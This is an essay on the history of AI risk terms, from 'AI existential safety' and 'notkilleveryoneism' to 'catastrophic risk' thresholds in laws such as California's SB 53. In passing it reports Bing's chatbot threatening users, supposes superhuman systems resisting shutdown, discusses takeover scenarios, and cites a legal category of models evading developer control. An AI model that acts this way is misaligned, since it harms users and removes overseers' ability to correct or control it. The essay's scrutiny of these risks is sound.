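| Preventing a driverless car from crashing | No | Yes | Partly, for example in deciding whom the car should protect | Yes, if the passenger wants to arrive unhurt |
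| Keeping humans able to shut down a superhuman system | Yes | Yes | Partly, for example in deciding who may shut it down | Only if the person it serves wants this |

The answers in the alignment column can change depending on whose wishes the system is meant to serve. A chatbot that insults a user who asked for insults is aligned with that user. A superhuman system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator, even if it resists everyone else's attempts to switch it off.

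Critch also scored areas of research out of ten for how much they would help existential safety, though he called the scores entirely subjective. They are surprising if you think of existential safety as ordinary safety taken more seriously. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", got 1. Fairness got 6, and interpretability (working out what is going on inside an AI system) and accountability each got 8.

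Critch scored robustness so low partly because companies already have a strong commercial reason to work on it. He scored fairness and accountability higher because he thought they would help society govern AI. By his scores, some ethicists were doing more to prevent extinction than some safety engineers, so the adjective "existential" did not simply separate serious safety researchers from ethics researchers.

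### Why solving alignment might not be enough

By 2020 many people used "alignment" and "existential safety" as near-synonyms. Critch thought this was a mistake, because a world full of AI systems that each do what their owners want could still destroy itself.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch compared this to pollution. Alice drives to work so that she arrives on time. Her exhaust does more harm than the drive does her good, but the harm is spread across everyone, so her own share is tiny. Everyone else makes the same calculation, and the air gets worse although nobody wanted that. Critch thought AI was most likely to cause extinction in this way, through competition among many systems and owners, with no single one responsible for the harm.

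Critch's other comparison was to a patient who sees a specialist without the insurer's approval and then gets a huge bill. The patient, the doctor, the office staff and the insurance company could each have prevented it, and none of them wanted it. Companies will work hard to make an AI system do what its customer wants, because otherwise they can't sell it, but Critch worried about failures that, like the bill, are nobody's job to prevent.

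Jack Koch (2020) took up this argument in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* after hearing the interview. Koch admitted having blurred safety with existential safety and having assumed, without much examination, that solving alignment would prevent an existential catastrophe. Koch doubted that this assumption would have come into question without separate words for the two. Engineers might make driverless cars perfectly safe, and humanity might still go extinct because of the way many AI systems interact.

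Koch's essay is good evidence that the distinction could change how someone thought about the problem, but weaker evidence that the term was spreading, since Koch was already interested in existential risk and took most of the argument from Critch. *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021), a blog post that restated the definitions, is also weaker evidence of spread because its author had worked with Critch.

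Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, disagreed with Critch in the comments on Critch's November post. He argued that powerful AI systems might try to do things nobody wants, and that giving developers better control over what their systems try to do would directly reduce this danger. He added that aligned systems could represent people in markets and democracies, or help institutions negotiate. Critch replied that making every individual more powerful does not automatically make society better at surviving, and might speed up its destruction.

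They disagreed about how much existing institutions could cope with once AI was available to everyone. This matters a lot for choosing what to work on, but it doesn't weaken the case for having two terms, because Christiano's claim that alignment is a good way to reach existential safety is hard to even state if the two terms mean the same thing.

In 2023, Krueger gave his own reasons for keeping them apart. A modest improvement in alignment might mostly increase demand for AI, since people buy more of a product that does what they ask. Even perfect alignment might not save us. If everyone woke up tomorrow a million times smarter, he wrote, the world might be over by noon. Some ways to reduce the danger also have nothing to do with alignment, such as international agreements or better methods for checking whether an AI system is trustworthy.

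Krueger returned to checking in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, where he calls it "the assurance problem". Developers train an AI system by trial and error, much as someone trains a dog with treats, so they can't look up what goals it has learned. A system might be well aligned without anyone having good grounds to believe it. Krueger thinks that when a company calls its model aligned, this means only that the model seems aligned to the company.

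### "AI accidents" and "AGI safety"

People had proposed other terms before ARCHES. Around 2017, someone on an online forum for effective altruists suggested saying "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had already used the word "accidents" for this kind of danger in 1984. The 2017 proposal was meant to put every failure on one scale, where a household robot that cooks the cat when told to "cook something for dinner" would be a small accident and a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paperclips would be a very large one.

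The word "accident" makes it clear that a machine can cause harm without being evil, which "AI risk" does not. People who doubted the danger of extinction could agree with everyone else about the least severe accidents and disagree only about the most severe. An official who might look silly bringing up human extinction in a meeting could safely bring up accidents.

Other people on the forum didn't like the name. One objected that an accident is a departure from a system's normal behaviour, while the real worry is a machine whose normal behaviour is destructive. Another pointed out that most of robotics could count as accident prevention, because robots often crash into things. The name might also attract money to the wrong work, as happened when chemists relabelled their research as nanotechnology. And if a survey asked AI researchers whether they cared about preventing accidents, many would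 say yes while thinking of cars.

The proposal also asked people who feared extinction to choose a broader word on purpose, which would probably have sped up the dilution.

"AGI safety" narrows the phrase to AI with abilities as broad as a person's, which excludes cars. But Critch and Krueger argued that an AI system might cause extinction without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence, in which case "AGI safety" would leave out part of the danger.

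"AI safety" can also leave out deliberate misuse. "Nuclear weapons safety" covers a bomb that goes off by mistake but not a launch ordered by a president. One researcher who uses "AGI safety" in the same way accepts that an AGI that obeyed a murderer's order to kill everyone would still count as a success for AGI safety. "Existential safety" avoids this odd result because it refers to the outcome rather than the machine's behavior.

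### From a paper to a report card

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has offered fellowships in AI existential safety and defined the term. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* covers research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and technical research that could make this extremely unlikely. It includes work such as preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles, or stopping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race, only if that work is part of a coherent plan to apply it to existential risk.

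This protects the meaning better than an adjective alone, because an applicant who works on car crashes can see from the definition that the work doesn't qualify without such a plan. However, the institute follows Bostrom's wider definition of existential risk instead of adopting Critch's wording. People have therefore used "existential safety" for preventing extinction, for preventing anything about as bad as extinction, and for protecting humanity's potential.

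Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, adopted Critch's November 2020 definition word for word. They used "AI existential safety" as the name of a field and traced its history from Alan Turing, through Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, to the present. Most of the people in the early part of that history had never called their subject "AI existential safety".

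The term probably reached its largest audience through the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies. Seven outside experts, including Krueger, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The categories include "Existential Safety", with four indicators, and "Current Harms", with nine. The summer 2026 edition, published in July, was still the latest on the institute's website in early December.

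| Company | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute writes that no company "exceeds C-" on existential safety, though the top grade was D+. The grades had been slightly worse in the winter edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that edition, which covered eight companies. The Independent reported that none of them got more than a D in this category and that five got an F.

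In the index, existential safety is one part of a wider "AI safety", which is how Critch said the two terms should relate. Grading it separately is also useful, because Anthropic's C+ alone does not show that the panel rated the company's work on current harms much higher than its work on preventing extinction.

These grades are one panel's opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a good reason to be careful with the grades, but it doesn't affect what the category means.

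Journalists have been less consistent with the name. Axios correctly reported that existential safety was the weakest category. The Independent called the same category "existential risk", which is close enough. But the headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) described the entire report card as "an existential safety index", although most of its categories are about other things. This applies the narrow term to a wider subject, which is how "AI safety" lost its own narrower meaning.

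### When people drop the adjective

The most practical objection to the term, made in a reply to Krueger's 2023 note, is that people easily shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", which brings back the association with self-driving cars. "Safety" also has other meanings that get in the way, such as in communities where a "safety" team deals with harassment.

Someone else replied that the part about cars was out of date, since few researchers at the leading AI companies still worked on them. That was fair, but by then "AI safety" could make people think of chatbots instead, so a listener who missed the word "existential" would still misunderstand the term.

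The most natural way to shorten "AI existential safety" is to drop "existential", which leaves "AI safety", the phrase it was meant to replace. People can usually shorten other long names without changing their meaning. Krueger often uses "X-safety", which is shorter and keeps the distinction, but only people who already know "x-risk" are likely to understand it.

"AI existential safety" has worked best in writing, where an author can define it once and then use it in full. It also works among specialists such as Krueger and Yarin Gal, who kept it distinct from "AI safety". It has had much less effect on how people talk in general. The British government founded an AI Safety Institute, and even the Future of Life Institute put "AI Safety" on the cover of its index and used the longer term only for a category inside.

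Krueger answered in 2023 that researchers should say what kind of technical work they do and keep "existential safety" for the problem that brings them together. The person who had raised the rounding objection also wanted a short name for the technical work, but couldn't think of a good one. Their best suggestion was to rename the forum where the discussion was taking place after the goal of AI not killing everyone.

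## "AI notkilleveryoneism": a name made hard to dilute

By 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), avoided describing his work as AI "safety" and said "alignment" instead. But in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022), which he posted that October under his username, he wrote that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need another word to go on meaning the same thing.

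He thought the word "safety" misled people about the goal. Some took it to mean building an AI too useless to do harm, and others took it to mean never accepting any risk. He would call an artificial general intelligence "safe" if releasing it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He reasoned that anyone who got the odds down that far, with a system powerful enough to matter, would have solved most of the problem and could then reduce the odds much further.

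Soares was following Yudkowsky, who had written that practically all the difficulty of alignment lay in making AI less than certain to kill literally everyone. He wrote that if there were any survivors, "you solved alignment". The term "AI notkilleveryoneism" names this minimum goal.

### Who coined it, and why

Yudkowsky probably coined the word, though the evidence is thin. Wiktionary's entry, which legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism* reproduces, credits him with coining it in 2023. In July of that year, a commenter on LessWrong wrote that Yudkowsky had "recently led a campaign" to replace "AI safety" and "AI alignment" with it. That makes him its main promoter but doesn't show that he coined it.

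The earliest use with a firm date is from late February 2023, in *AI #1*, the first of blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletters. He spelled it three ways in that issue: "dontkilleveryoneism", "Don't-Kill-Everyone-ism" and "Don't-Kill-Everyoneism". This suggests that the word was new, or at least had no settled form. Yudkowsky posts a great deal on Twitter (now X), so he could easily have used it there earlier.

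Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, that was insulting and threatening people. It told one user that its rules were more important than not harming him. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five messages and each user to fifty messages a day. This was a sensible way to stop the strangest conversations, but it had nothing to do with human extinction. Mowshowitz was writing about both subjects and needed a heading for extinction. He described racism and inequality in AI systems as a "very real" problem, but a different one that was "hijacking the term 'AI Safety'".

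Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in ruder terms. Another LessWrong commenter quoted him as saying that "AI safety" now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". Someone replied that this was wrong because people usually call those topics AI ethics.

Many researchers did keep the two labels separate. But the article in The Conversation that called bias an AI safety issue came out that same month, so Yudkowsky had a point about how the public was starting to understand the phrase.

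### Why choose such an ugly word?

"Safety" can apply to any harm, so people can widen "AI safety" to cover a hiring program that unfairly favours men without misusing the word. They could not use "notkilleveryoneism" for the same program, because the term refers only to killing everyone.

A forum commenter made a related point while contrasting "AI-don't-kill-everyone-ists" with "AI-don't-say-mean-things-ists". Almost every human in recorded history would agree about whether an AI had killed everyone, but what counts as a mean thing to say changes quickly, and even the people most concerned about it disagree. A word tied to killing everyone therefore has a much steadier meaning than one tied to saying mean things.

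The same commenter thought that sharing a name had political drawbacks. Voters who found the campaign against offensive chatbots overbearing might mistake warnings about extinction for a new excuse to pursue the same policies, and stop listening. Lobbyists can ask a politician to reconsider, but they can't ask millions of annoyed voters.

Someone answered that the two problems share a cause. If engineers can't stop users from making a chatbot swear, they probably can't stop a more powerful system from destroying the planet when someone's instructions imply that it should. This is a good argument for studying both problems with the same methods, but it doesn't mean they should share a name.

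Yudkowsky and Soares later defended the principle behind such a name without using the word itself. *Aligned to whom?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses whose values a superintelligence should follow. They favour "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be. But they ask readers not to let even this idea delay a ban on superintelligence, because people who disagree about religion and politics can still agree that they don't want to die. They write that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity" except survival itself.

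The term's awkwardness also makes it harder to dilute. A company can put "safety" on its website to reassure customers, but a "notkilleveryoneism team" would worry them. Few organisations would want to use the word, so few would have a reason to broaden its meaning.

The name is awkward for researchers too. A doctoral student can put "AI safety" on a grant application but probably wouldn't risk "AI notkilleveryoneism". Yudkowsky disliked how fundable and publishable topics had taken over the old phrase. A name that is hard to fund or publish under keeps those topics out, but it also lacks the respectability that people wanted when they adopted "AI safety" around 2015. A civil servant would find it harder to persuade a minister to take extinction seriously using a word that sounds like a joke.

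The name is also awkward to use. It has no natural short form, which protects it from losing its meaning the way "AI existential safety" does when shortened, but people tend to replace long words with short ones. A person who holds the view would have to be called a "notkilleveryoneist", which is hard to say quickly and harder to fit in a headline.

Taken literally, the word also describes nearly everyone. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked who on earth would want to be a "not-notkilleveryoneist". Even someone who thinks the danger is science fiction doesn't want AI to kill everyone. The name describes what its users want, but they differ from other people mostly in what they think might happen.

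Soares's objection to "safety" also applies to "AI notkilleveryoneism". He complained that calling the problem "safety" reduces it to one of its parts, since his real goal was for the distant future to go very well. Avoiding everyone's death is an even smaller part of that goal. The narrower term makes sense if the aim is to win agreement on the most urgent part first, but it leaves the larger project without a name.

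### Where people used it

By March, in the third issue of his newsletter, *AI #3* (2023), Mowshowitz had settled on the spelling "NotKillEveryoneism". He used it in the heading of a regular section on bad arguments about the danger, such as the claim that several superintelligent systems would keep one another in check. He also divided the issue into sixteen sections on what AI was doing at the time and eight on "not destroying all value in the universe".

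In a post on MIRI's blog on 21 March 2023, Soares described a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem" that he thought people had largely overlooked. Five months earlier, he had said that he might need a new word. He now used one, but kept "alignment" in brackets after it, which helped readers who would not have understood the new term alone.

Others picked up the term that spring. *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023), a short blog post from May, welcomed people suddenly being able to talk about the danger in public. An open letter had called for a pause in AI development, and Yudkowsky had replied that a pause was not enough. The post's author thought even "notkilleveryoneism" understated the stakes, but still found it weird to say that they were higher than "merely killing all humans".

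Yudkowsky used plainer language for a general audience. In his reply to the open letter, published in Time in March 2023, he wrote about safety in the sense of "not killing literally everyone". The phrase expresses the full meaning of the coinage, and readers who have never visited an AI forum can understand it immediately.

The best-known user of the word is probably a Twitter account called "AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes", which posts jokes and warnings about AI. The awkward name suits a joke account, which doesn't need to look respectable. But the older term "AI safety" still appears in the account's handle, AISafetyMemes, and in the name of AI Safety Info, a website that adopted an index of memes mostly from this account.

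The word appears mainly on forums, blogs and social media, among people who already know the argument. No major newspaper seems to use it as the usual name for the subject. Nobody has published a reliable count of how often people use it, and a count would be hard to interpret because it would include every mention of the memes account.

In one forum discussion, someone argued that most of humanity was already on "team 'AI Notkilleveryoneism'", and that the real task was to let people know they were in the majority. The other person cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12% disagreed. But this person still thought the movement looked tiny, and said they were "extremely confused" that it could be both a small minority and a majority.

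The survey measured an opinion, while the movement consists of people who act on it. Similarly, most people oppose cruelty to animals, but few belong to an animal welfare group. "Notkilleveryoneism" can refer to either the opinion or the movement, so the two are easy to confuse.

People were still using the word in mid-2025, but it is unclear how common it was by 2026. Two pieces from that year suggest that writers didn't see it as the obvious choice. Krueger's account of how the meaning of "AI safety" changed mentions "AI existential safety" as the answer to dilution, but not "notkilleveryoneism". That September, Hendrycks revived "hx-risk" as a term for the threat to humans in particular.

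### "Doomer" fills the gap

The commenter who described Yudkowsky's campaign in July 2023 thought it had backfired. People had been told to stop saying "AI safety", but the replacement was unsuitable and hadn't caught on, so the movement had no name that its own members endorsed. People were still bound to call it something, because it was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a serious political programme. The commenter felt forced to choose between the inaccurate "AI safety" and the rude "doomer", picked "doomer", and offered to switch as soon as the group agreed on a name.

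This was a reply to a post that asked people to avoid the word "doomer". The post mainly argued that the label turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "I think there's a 60% chance of disaster" can change the number next week, which may be harder for someone who has become a doomer and has friends who are doomers. The label also makes it easier to dismiss a person without answering their argument, and most people called doomers did not choose the label.

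"Doomer" is also ambiguous. When the post's author asked people at a party what it meant, some said it meant anyone who put the chance of doom at about 80% or more. Others included people who thought the danger was worth worrying about even at 5%, and a third group meant particular researchers around MIRI. In discussions of climate change, a doomer is often someone who thinks disaster is inevitable and trying to prevent it is pointless. Few people who worry about AI think that, but the word can make campaigners sound as if they have given up.

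"Doomer" isn't always an insult. According to one reply, people in several Berkeley organisations used it simply to describe a set of views, and some people call themselves doomers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the dangers of AI that works more like a human brain, admits in *Response to nostalgebraist* (Byrnes, 2024) that calling himself a doomer is probably bad for clear thinking and for public relations, but adds that "it sounds cool."

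The alternatives all had problems. The post suggested "AI pessimist", but a commenter pointed out that the AI ethicists Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender are very pessimistic about AI but harshly critical of people who predict doom. "AI optimist" is no clearer, because it could describe someone who expects AI to go well, someone who expects a treaty to stop superintelligence from being built, or someone who expects AI to replace humanity and looks forward to it.

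Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried sorting people by their estimates of the chance of doom. "AGI risk fractionalists" put it below 2%, the "AGI-wary" at 2–20%, the "AGI-alarmed" at 20–80% and the "AGI-grim" above 80%. These labels are much more precise than "doomer", but they didn't catch on either. One reader of the July 2023 post preferred "MIRI-style pessimist" because it covered a whole set of beliefs, including that AI would become dangerous very quickly, but that term works only for people who know what MIRI is.

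The complaint that Yudkowsky left the movement nameless is partly fair. "Notkilleveryoneism" was a poor replacement for everyday use, especially for referring to people. But a better name probably wouldn't have got rid of "doomer", because opponents don't have to use the name supporters choose and often want a dismissive one. Another commenter on the post said that being easy to dismiss was the purpose of such a label.

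### Does "everyone" claim too much?

Another objection is that "kill everyone" doesn't describe what some people worried about AI think is most likely. They fear that AI will take over the world but expect at least some humans to survive.

Byrnes came to this question through an argument by nostalgebraist, who said that people who use the word "notkilleveryoneism" don't mean these "regular-Joe words" the way an ordinary person would. Everybody alive today will probably die eventually, with or without AI, so nostalgebraist argued that these people are really worried about the long-term future and which kinds of beings will inherit it.

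Byrnes answered that they worry both that a future run by AI could be bad and that AI systems could murder them or their children. He imagined a child who dreams of becoming a famous inventor, then decides that working on Zelda games for Nintendo would be better. The child can do neither if AI kills them first. Byrnes saw nothing dishonest in leading with the reason most people find intuitive, since an average person has every right not to be murdered and probably has no worked-out opinion about the distant future.

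A commenter then objected to the word on factual grounds. They thought that if AI systems took over, the chance that literally every human would die was below 50%, although there was a substantial chance that at least a billion people would. An AI might care about humans a tiny bit, just as humans probably wouldn't wipe out every alien they met, and it might also keep people alive as part of a bargain. The commenter thought Soares and Yudkowsky had been "somewhat disingenuous", because they talk about everyone dying but concede under pressure that some people might not. Yudkowsky, for example, has mentioned that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

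Byrnes took the commenter to accept "notkilleveryoneism" as a name for the problem, and to be willing to discuss whether takeover is more than 90% likely, but to object when people combined the two into a claim that everyone is more than 90% likely to die. The commenter replied that they didn't mind even that claim from people who had seriously considered the counterarguments. They objected mainly to the name, which they thought was misleading by default when the person using it didn't expect a takeover to kill literally everyone. They compared it to someone saying they work on stopping Vladimir Putin from killing everybody in the United States, which is a good goal but gives a false picture of the danger. If asked whether they expected him to do that, the person would have to say no, and explain that they really work on keeping him from gaining more power.

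Byrnes said that he didn't use "notkilleveryoneism" himself but sometimes said "extinction risk". He agreed that he should check whether his estimate for extinction was much lower than the one for takeover. He searched his old writing and found nothing he wanted to change, because he had rarely given a number for extinction. The commenter apologised for singling him out.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will take over, and a 40% chance that a takeover would kill everyone. That makes the chance of extinction 12%, and the chance of a takeover with survivors 18%. If they say they work on notkilleveryoneism, the name covers only the 12%, which is less than half of the takeover risk that worries them. But if they say there is a 30% chance of everyone dying, they are giving a figure two and a half times their own estimate.

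*Levels of Doom* (2025) defends restricting "AI notkilleveryoneism" to extinction, calling the restriction "a good fence to maintain". It distinguishes extinction from "disempowerment", in which humans survive without control over their future, and both from "eutopia", a future that is good for humanity. Many people today have little power over the world and feel all right about it, so a warning about disempowerment may not alarm them. If someone who fears extinction talks about "existential risk" instead because it is easier to defend, some of the audience may conclude that the danger isn't so bad.

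The same post also explains why the word "everyone" can be a distraction. Yudkowsky predicts extinction, but many of his arguments would still hold if AI systems took over and cared just enough about humans to keep some of us alive. Proving that a few people would survive would therefore leave most of his case intact, but the "everyone" in the name makes it easy for critics to focus on the survivors.

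I think the commenter's objection is sound when the word is part of a forecast but weaker when it only names a goal, since people can reasonably work to prevent an outcome they consider unlikely.

### Why the meaning held

"Notkilleveryoneism" has never come to mean making chatbots polite, probably in part because the wording is so literal that using it that way would sound ridiculous.

The wording has done less to stop the term from drifting towards other enormous harms. In February 2023 Mowshowitz was already explaining it as the desire for AI not to kill all people "and not wipe out all value in the universe", which is a second and much larger goal. The label can also be applied to researchers who expect some people to survive. Wiktionary defines "AI notkilleveryoneism" even more loosely, as "AI safety", the phrase it was supposed to replace, and mentions human extinction only as an example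 of the harms to prevent.

"Notkilleveryoneism" has kept its meaning more because few people use it than because of its wording. "AI safety" widened as academics, companies and governments adopted it and applied it to their own work. Hardly any of them wanted "notkilleveryoneism", so it never came under the same pressure. A test of whether the literal wording could withstand that pressure would need something like a large company with a notkilleveryoneism department, whose managers were tempted to have it handle other problems too, such as offensive jokes.

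The ugly name gave outsiders little reason to repeat it, and they were the people Yudkowsky most needed to reach. He could fairly reply that the name was partly meant to put such companies off, but an obscure technical term or a private code word would have done that too, without helping him warn the public.

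## "Catastrophic risk": a term defined by numbers

Companies and legislators mostly chose "catastrophic risk" for official documents because it sounds less alarmist than "existential risk". Legislators who regulate AI also have to tell companies when their duties begin, and they can define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or an amount of damage. A court could measure those, but would struggle to decide whether an event had permanently curtailed humanity's potential.

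The term also separates very large harms from the everyday ones that "AI safety" had come to include. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing the dangers of its models. The company limited its commitments to "catastrophic risks" and said they complemented its work on "other areas of AI safety", such as misinformation, bias and toxicity. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a law firm's later guide for businesses, draws a similar distinction between that state's law on catastrophic risk and most state AI laws, which focus on problems like bias and discrimination. Wharton's *SB 53*, a guide to California's equivalent law, describes "catastrophic risk" as a common term in AI governance circles.

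"Catastrophic risk" has a drawback as a term for extinction, because most catastrophes leave most people alive. Documents differ on how many people must be hurt for a risk to count as catastrophic.

### Ten million deaths

The older phrase is "global catastrophic risk". In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Ćirković collected essays by 25 experts on dangers including nuclear war, terrorism, global warming and artificial intelligence. They used the phrase for anything that could cause death and destruction on a global scale, which covers existential risks as well as disasters from which humanity would recover.

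The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a web page about the book, puts the cut-off for a global catastrophe somewhere between two examples. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not qualify. A flu pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region escaped unharmed. The page says that a precise figure isn't necessary "at this stage".

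That leaves a thousandfold gap. At least one early reader, Baum (2009), treated the upper reference point as the threshold. Baum's review of the book gave its definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more.

A rough range was good enough for the book's purpose, and no fines depended on which side of the line a disaster fell. The institute wanted researchers to study these dangers together because attention is scarce, prevention is expensive, and someone has to decide which dangers to address first. Some of them also work in similar ways. A large asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the atmosphere and change the climate.

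Even the upper reference point is a long way from extinction. Ten million people is about one in 800 of those alive today.

### A federal law with no number

In June 2022, four US senators introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, a bill to make the government assess such dangers. Congress passed a version that December as part of a larger law. The enacted text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It gives no figure for deaths or dollars. The Act mainly requires officials to assess and report on the risks, so it could do without an exact threshold, as the 2008 book did.

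The Act also defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This definition is much simpler than Bostrom's and leaves out lost potential. State legislators who later chose "catastrophic" could have used "existential", since it had already appeared in American legislation.

Congress also used "catastrophic" for smaller disasters. The same Act defines a "catastrophic incident" as any disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area", so a hurricane could qualify. The Act adds the word "global" when it means harm to civilisation as a whole, and the state laws on AI don't use that word.

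The bill's definition loosened a little in Congress. As introduced, the bill defined "global catastrophic and existential threats" as those that could seriously harm or destroy civilisation worldwide, or cause human extinction. The enacted definition omits the original phrase "at the global scale" and adds threats that could cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", so a long national power cut might qualify.

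### From thousands of deaths to fifty

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a threshold far below 10 million deaths. It defined catastrophic risk as "large-scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition covered only harm that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. A footnote added that the worst catastrophes could be much worse than this. An event that killed 5,000 people would have met Anthropic's definition, though the Future of Humanity Institute had excluded even one that killed 10,000.

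Policies like Anthropic's then influenced the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

California's first attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), used the term "critical harm" instead. The bill passed in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The term covered the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused "mass casualties". It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted.

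The definition set no number for "mass casualties", so a developer could not have known whether 20 deaths were enough. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's purpose as reducing the risk of "catastrophic harms", so people discussing the bill were already using the word "catastrophic".

In 2025, California's legislators adopted the term "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 and set a casualty threshold for it. One version of the bill put the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. By September the threshold was more than 50, according to another Assembly analysis, and that figure became law on 29 September.

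The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

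- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act also set numerical thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the original law as covering "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damage. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), the governor signed the law on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026.

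The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and copies California's definition almost word for word. A fall in share value does not count towards the definition's billion-dollar threshold. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the same definition and an effective date of 1 January 2027.

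The amendment also made the law apply to fewer companies and reduced the penalties, so New York weakened the law overall while halving the number of victims that defines a catastrophe. Its legislators were bringing the law closer to California's, and they probably adopted the lower number along with the rest of the wording.

| Date | Document | Term | People | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
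| 2008 | *Global Catastrophic Risks* | Global catastrophic risk | 10 million deaths count; 10,000 do not | $10 trillion counts; $10 billion does not |
| December 2022 | US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Global catastrophic risk | No number; serious harm to civilisation worldwide | No number |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy, version 1.0 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
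| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| Earlier in 2025 | California's SB 53, earlier version | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53, as enacted | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
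| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | Critical harm | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| March 2026 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Catastrophic risk | No number; existential threats are an example | No number |

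### How far the bar fell

On Baum's reading of the book, the threshold fell from 10 million deaths in 2008 to about 50 in SB 53, a factor of 200,000. The book's page gives only 10,000 deaths as too few and 10 million as enough, so the true factor is somewhere between 200 and 200,000. SB 53 also widens the gap by counting serious injuries, so an incident could qualify without killing anyone.

The monetary threshold fell less, by a factor of between 10 and 10,000 on the same comparison, ignoring inflation. It hasn't fallen steadily, because SB 53's threshold of $1 billion is twice the one in SB 1047.

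Even the smallest of these factors changes what the term covers. Suppose a company's most advanced model, working without supervision, defrauds investors of $1.2 billion. California's definition includes theft by false pretences, so the risk of this would count as catastrophic even though no one would die. The same fraud would have been far too small to count in 2008, because the institute had ruled out even a disaster costing $10 billion.

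The comparison is slightly unfair to California, because the 2008 book was about *global* catastrophes and SB 53 doesn't claim to be. In ordinary English, a flood that kills 60 people is catastrophic. Much of the change came from dropping "global", just as people turn "AI existential safety" back into "AI safety" by dropping "existential".

### Does a low legal threshold dilute the word?

One defence of the low number is that a law has to address small disasters to prevent larger ones. A model that can help someone kill 60 people with a nerve agent may have a successor that can help kill 60,000, and a sensible legislature would ask companies to take precautions before the larger attack.

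This defence is weaker than it looks, because SB 53 defines a *risk*, and a company can have duties concerning a risk before anyone is hurt. Large developers have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They also have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of these risks from using their models internally. Legislators could have imposed the same duties for risks of 10 million deaths.

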